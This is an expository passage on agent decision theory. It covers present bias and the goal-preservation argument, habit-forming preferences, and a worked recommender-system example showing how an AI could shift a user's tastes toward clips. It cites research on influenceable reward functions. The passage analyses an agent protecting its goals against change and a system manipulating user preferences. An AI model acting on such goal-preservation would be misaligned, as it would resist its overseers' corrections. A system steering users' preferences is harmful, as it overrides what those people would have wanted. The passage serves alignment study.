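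A naive agent with present bias might never get round to protecting its goal. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, the benefit of acting today is worth 9.58, which is less than the cost of 10. Acting tomorrow looks worthwhile, because the benefit, also delayed by a day, is worth 9.10 today and the cost is only 7.60. If the agent can always postpone the decision, it will plan every day to protect its goal the next day.

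The two arguments can also conflict over what the agent should preserve. If the gym-goer passes on its discount function unchanged, its later self will abandon the plan, so it must change the function for the plan to be carried out. For an exponential agent without a habit, preserving the discount function also preserves the plan, and most statements of the goal-preservation argument do not need to distinguish the two. For the gym-goer, "the agent will protect its goal" could refer to either one, and the two readings give opposite predictions about whether the agent will modify itself.

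Suppose an agent knows that A is habit-forming, so that using A will make it value A more. If it judges future outcomes by the tastes it will have then, the habit is part of its present goal and it has no reason to avoid the change. An agent that judges them by its current tastes may avoid A to keep those tastes. Both agents can predict their own behaviour perfectly, so more foresight would not remove the difference between them.

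### Preferences that an agent's actions influence

The same question arises when an agent's actions change someone else's preferences. Suppose a recommendation system shows a user either news or short clips on each of three days. The user initially values a day of news at 6 and a day of clips at 5, but after one day of clips she values a day of clips at 9. We ignore discounting at first.

| Tastes used to judge the outcome | News on all three days | Clips on all three days |
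|---|---|---|
| Her tastes on each day | 18 | 23 |
| Her original tastes | 18 | 15 |
| Her tastes after watching clips | 18 | 27 |

A system that maximizes the user's satisfaction each day will show her clips, although she would have objected at the start. Afterwards she will approve, but if the system had shown only news, she would have approved of that instead. Asking her therefore doesn't settle which policy is better, because the policy determines her answer.

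*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies this problem with a formal model in which a system can influence the preferences it serves. The paper argues that methods which assume fixed preferences may reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want. It also compares eight definitions of what the system should aim for, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

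The system's choice also depends on how much weight it gives to future days. If it counts only today, it shows news, which is worth 6 today, while clips are worth 5. If it gives tomorrow a weight of w and ignores later days, clips are worth 5 + 9w and news 6 + 6w, so it shows clips when w is above 1/3. A shorter horizon can reduce the incentive to change the user's tastes, but it doesn't remove it when the effect is quick. If clips became more attractive within the same day, even a system that ignored tomorrow might show them.

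The user's choice rule, a habit, stays fixed throughout this example, and the system changes her ranking by choosing her history. A learned agent with a history-dependent rule can be influenced in the same way. Anyone who can write its context or decide which tasks it does first may be able to change what it chooses later without changing its weights.
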